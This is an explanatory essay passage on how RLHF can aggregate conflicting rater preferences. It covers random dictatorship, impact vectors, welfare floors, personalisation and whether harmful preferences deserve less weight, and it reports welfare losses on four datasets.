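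Choosing replies at random produces contradictory answers to the same question, and it works badly when one side wants to prevent something. Although the cautious raters control 40% of the replies, a user who asks the painkiller question three times has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of seeing the number at least once. The company could draw once for each user and keep the result, but then some worried parents would never get the number, however often they asked.

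### Measuring who gains and who loses

To compare such methods, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each model by an **impact vector**, a list of how much the model delivers of each feature that people care about. For each question, they take the difference in features between two possible replies and multiply it by

(the chance that the model gives the first reply − ½)

They then average over all questions. Subtracting a half means that a model that tosses a coin has an impact of zero.

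For example, suppose users ask two questions equally often. The replies to the first differ by two units of caution, and the model gives the more cautious one 90% of the time. The replies to the second differ by two units of detail, and the model gives the more detailed one 25% of the time. The model's impact is ½ × 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 on caution and ½ × 2 × (−0.25) = −0.25 on detail.

A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by how much the person values that feature. Someone who values caution at 3 and detail at 1 gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.95. Someone who values caution at −1 and detail at 2 gets −1 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.9, so this person would be better off with a coin toss.

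Because welfare is a simple sum, finding the model with the highest average welfare is a standard linear maximisation problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model with one consistent set of rewards can give each person the expected welfare they would get under random dictatorship, or as close to it as one likes. This supports the rival hypothesis, because it means a model can have a coherent reward and still give minorities proportional influence.

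Proportional influence can be costly for people who care a great deal. Suppose one person in 100 values a reply at 1,000 more than the alternative, and the other 99 mildly prefer the alternative by 1 each. The first reply is far better in total, but random dictatorship gives it only 1% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly the rule can do in cases like this. They then measured how much average welfare it lost on four real datasets, compared with the best achievable:

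| Dataset | What people chose between | Average split | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 83/17 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two chatbot responses | 80/20 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 76/24 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a trolley problem | 70/30 | 41.8% |

The losses were larger where people disagreed more, which is where a company would be most tempted to use the rule. But welfare varied less from person to person under the rule than under ordinary RLHF or the model with the highest average welfare, at least when people nearly always chose what they preferred.

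These figures depend on the assumption that preferences are additive in the chosen features. The researchers checked this by adding squared terms. This improved predictions of people's choices only in the kidney data, and it hardly changed the conclusions there. The food data came from only 19 people.

### Setting a floor under each person's welfare

Random dictatorship still left some people in the chatbot data worse off than a coin toss would. A company can prevent this by maximising average welfare while guaranteeing a minimum level for each person, or for the average member of each group. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this gives the same result as maximising a weighted average in which people who would otherwise fall below the minimum get extra weight, so it protects dissenters by counting them more than other people.

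On the chatbot data, this kept everyone above the chosen floor but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of the loss. The reason is clearest in an extreme case, where one person's preferences are the exact reverse of everyone else's. Anything that makes the others better off than a coin toss makes this person worse off than one, so a floor of zero leaves everybody with the welfare of a coin toss.

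Real preferences are rarely exact opposites. The floor also applies to a person's welfare across all questions, so the cautious raters can lose on painkillers if the model suits them better on other questions. But the method gives extra weight to people who appear to be losing, so everyone has a reason to overstate their losses.

### Different answers for different users

Many disagreements don't require a compromise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that an assistant that adapts to each user can serve people with unusual tastes better without serving anyone else worse. For example, it can give an engineer technical detail and a beginner an analogy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism.

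The evidence that personalised models serve users better is fairly good. The position paper cites gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. The computing demands seem manageable, since one system can run thousands of small user-specific add-ons on a single graphics processor.

The social objections are more serious. An assistant that knows what persuades a particular user can manipulate them more effectively, and it can infer political views or health conditions from harmless-looking preferences. It might also show people only opinions they already share. The paper replies that a single model has the opposite fault, citing a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Both problems could be real, so this reply doesn't show that personalisation is the smaller risk.

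It proposes "bounded personalization", which would let users choose tone, length and technical level, require safeguards for value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. This division is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the hardest disagreements. Someone planning an overdose would choose the permissive setting, so letting each user decide would give the cautious raters nothing they wanted. Personalization also can't settle decisions that allow only one outcome, such as which patient should get a kidney when the people a hospital surveyed disagree.

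People also disagree about where the boundary lies. Some would treat a frank answer about drugs as a matter of personal taste, others as a danger to third parties. The paper suggests settling this through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. That would again require a collective decision, and some people would be overruled.

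### Should some views count for less?

The methods above protect a view because people hold it, regardless of its content. If 10% of raters prefer replies that insult a religious minority, a perfectly calibrated ensemble will give 10% of its weight to rewards that favour the insults. Under MaxMin-RLHF, those raters could become the worst-off group, and training would then focus entirely on satisfying them.

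The argument for discounting a preference for insults is that, unlike a preference for short answers, it concerns how other people are treated. If it counts like any other preference, how well the targets are protected depends on how many people dislike them. Giving every rater equal weight is meant to treat people fairly, so it seems odd to use it to help some of them treat others badly.

The difficulty is finding a rule that picks out harmful views and not merely unpopular ones. In their work on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues give a way to remove "outlier" rewards, to prevent a model from endorsing behaviour that most people would strongly reject. Outliers disagree with the population much more often than the best possible reward does. If they disagree at least five times as often, they can make up at most a quarter of a perfectly calibrated ensemble, and removing them leaves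 a typical error of at most 25 percentage points.

But this test measures only disagreement, so it would not distinguish someone who defends a persecuted minority from someone who insults it if both were equally unusual. It is also least able to identify outliers where people disagree most. In one of their datasets, about 63% of raters share the majority's view on an average pair, so even the best reward disagrees with raters about 37% of the time, and the worst possible one about 63%. The theorem covers only rewards that disagree at least twice as often as the best, or about 74% of the time here, so no reward in that dataset could count as an outlier.

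Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a rule based on effects, which limits how far the model may lower everyone else's average welfare to accommodate one person. People who reach the limit get less weight relative to others. In a large population, the adjustment to any one person's weight is tiny. More importantly, "harm" here means that other people get less of what they want, so someone with an unpopular but reasonable view can cause it just by being hard to accommodate. That might be the same person a welfare floor would protect.

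It may be better to restrict what the assistant does than to restrict whose views count. The company could forbid insults even if most raters wanted them, and still give those raters full weight on every other question. Nobody would then have to judge the raters as people or guess their motives from their ratings.

Someone still has to decide what to forbid, and could use that power to suppress inconvenient opinions. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets their weights and floors could do the same. They point out that ordinary RLHF already gives this power to whoever chooses the raters, though the consequences are harder to see.
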